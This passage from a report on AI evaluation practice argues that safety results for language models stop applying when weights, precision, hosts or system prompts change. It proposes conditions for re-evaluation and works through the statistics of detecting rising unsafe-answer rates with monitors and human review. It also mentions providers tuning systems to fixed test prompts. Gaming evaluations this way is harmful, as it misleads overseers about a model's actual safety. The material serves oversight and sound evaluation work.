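A version number alone can be too vague. Kadadekar ran two commits of the same benchmark program on the same GPU with the same libraries. The older one crashed in all five compiled runs, while the newer one worked. Precision labels can also be vague. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, argues that in the cases he examined, they understate a model's compression by a factor of three to 14.

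Ferrara also reports that compressed models kept passing refusal tests but produced unprompted stereotypes in 24% to 27% of open-ended answers. The rate barely changed with the level of compression, and he says it is uncertain whether more compression makes a model more biased. The finding is stronger evidence that refusal tests miss other harms than that compression causes stereotyping. The record should therefore name the safety property tested as well as the setting.

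An outsider usually can't connect such a record to a commercial service. Connecting a safety evaluation to a service requires knowing which version the developer evaluated, which version the service is running, and which changes lead to a new evaluation. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies, and none of the 13 documented all three. The paper's small experiments also found differences in behaviour between services offering DeepSeek V3, and between languages within one deployment. Because the providers don't say exactly what they serve, outsiders can't tell whether precision, software, a system prompt or something else caused the differences.

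*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found the same gap at nine developers and seven hosts. All nine developers offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, and seven published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had evaluated, and no developer gave outsiders a way to check that the version they were using was the one evaluated. Only one researcher did the scoring, though a second checked the evidence. The scores cover only public information, and providers may keep better records internally.

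A model's name can stay the same while the model changes. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the name "deepseek-chat" referred to successive models over 19 months. The same model can also run differently at different companies. Together AI served OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq did not disclose its precision. Microsoft's Azure by default adds a content filter that OpenAI's own service lacks.

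An operator who buys access through a routing service faces more uncertainty, because requests for one named model may go to several hosts with different filters, hidden system prompts or software. Where possible, the operator should send all requests to one host and test through it. If the router can switch hosts without notice, a test through one host covers only that host.

Providers could identify deployments more precisely. Replicate, for example, labels each deployment with a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so evaluators can return to the version they tested. A hash of the model's files would still not identify the GPU or the other requests in the batch, so the record also needs the remaining fields.

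### Changes that reopen the certificate

Any of the following should send a setting back through the decision procedure:

- new weights, including small fine-tuning updates;
- a change to any recorded field, unless the certificate already covers the resulting combination;
- a change in the requests, such as a new language, much longer conversations or a new method of attack;
- a discovered fault in the evidence, such as a judge that mislabels one style of answer or a feature that never switched on during the test;
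- an unexplained change in the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, or a rise in failures in production.

New weights are the most important reason to reopen the question. *The Moving Target* (2026) tracked successive releases in four lines of open models. Changes in its combined safety score between releases had a standard deviation of about 7.5 percentage points. That estimate is rough because it comes from only eight transitions, but it is more than twice Kadadekar's three-point margin. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* considers models that keep updating while they serve users. The reference result for such a model starts to go out of date as soon as the model learns something new. A certificate could cover saved versions of the model, but not the continuously changing one.

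Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring a full re-evaluation after a large shift in capability or refusal, updated documentation after a measurable drift in behaviour, and a logged disclosure after a change to a component such as the system prompt or router. Disclosing a component change is not enough for a certificate, because a new system prompt can change refusal as much as new weights can. Abraham and Bucknall also warn that providers may tune their systems to a fixed set of test prompts. An issuer can reduce that risk by keeping some prompts private and replacing them regularly.

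### What production monitoring can detect

Monitoring can reveal common failures quickly, but detecting rare ones requires very large samples. Suppose a model normally gives unsafe answers to a share $p$ of harmful requests, and a change doubles that rate. Reviewers who read $10/p$ answers to such requests should expect about 10 failures normally and 20 after the change. An alarm set at 16 failures would go off about 5% of the time without the change and about 84% of the time with it.

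| Normal unsafe rate | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing one failure | Answers needed to detect a doubling |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 300 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 1,000,000 |

These are answers to harmful requests. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a service must receive ten million requests to get 10,000 harmful ones. A service that receives a million harmful requests a month would need to review a tenth of its answers to them to notice within that month that the share of unsafe answers had risen from 0.01% to 0.02%. That rise would cause about 100 additional unsafe answers over the month.

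Nobody can read that many answers, so an automatic judge has to grade most of them, and its errors can hide a change in the unsafe rate. The judge in the earlier example catches 80% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. If the true unsafe rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the share of flagged answers rises only from 2.08% to 2.16%. Detecting that rise takes about 210,000 answers instead of 10,000. A tiny change in the judge's error rate would produce the same rise.

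Human review of the flagged answers works much better. With this judge, 12,500 answers would produce about 260 flags. Reviewers who read all of them would normally confirm about 10 failures, or about 20 if the failure rate doubled, so the alarm at 16 works again.

Monitoring works better still when the server logs its setting with each answer. Suppose one server pool handles 5% of the traffic, and a faulty update there raises the unsafe rate from 0.1% to 1%. The average across the service rises only to 0.145%, and detecting that increase takes about 35,000 reviewed answers. In a sample of 1,000 from the affected pool alone, reviewers would expect ten failures instead of one. An alarm triggered by five or more failures would catch the fault about 97% of the time. If the service has 20 pools of equal size, sampling 1,000 answers from each takes 20,000 reviews and has about a 7% chance of a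 false alarm somewhere.

Replaying fixed prompts takes much less work than testing for harm, but it only detects whether the setting has changed. With batch-invariant kernels and greedy decoding, an unchanged server should return the same text every time. If an update altered the text for 1% of prompts like these, replaying 500 of them would have a more than 99% chance of revealing it. With ordinary kernels, text can differ between runs even on an unchanged server, so the rate of differences after an update has to be compared with that normal rate.

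Users of hosted models can run a similar check. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that researchers publish a small set of such probes, a machine-readable record of the system they used, and a script for rerunning the check. A certificate could include the same items. If a probe's output changes, testers should look more closely, and they can use matched pairs to find out whether safety changed.

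### Rules on reusing an evaluation

Regulation offers limited guidance on when a change in serving requires a new evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall observe that the EU AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models require documentation and monitoring, but that such frameworks often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining when a provider must re-evaluate. The European Commission's guidelines give an indicative compute threshold for a substantial modification, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning. Switching to an 8-bit cache involves no training, so it would not reach such a threshold.

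US medical-device regulation has a closer precedent, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to a device and how it will test them, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews this plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan without a new submission for each one.

A certificate for a language model could work in much the same way. The issuer would list the serving changes the operator expects to make, such as a higher batch limit or a new vLLM version, and specify the comparison, number of prompts and margin for each. For each listed change, the operator would run the agreed comparison and keep the certificate only if the result passed. The operator would refer any unlisted change back to the issuer.
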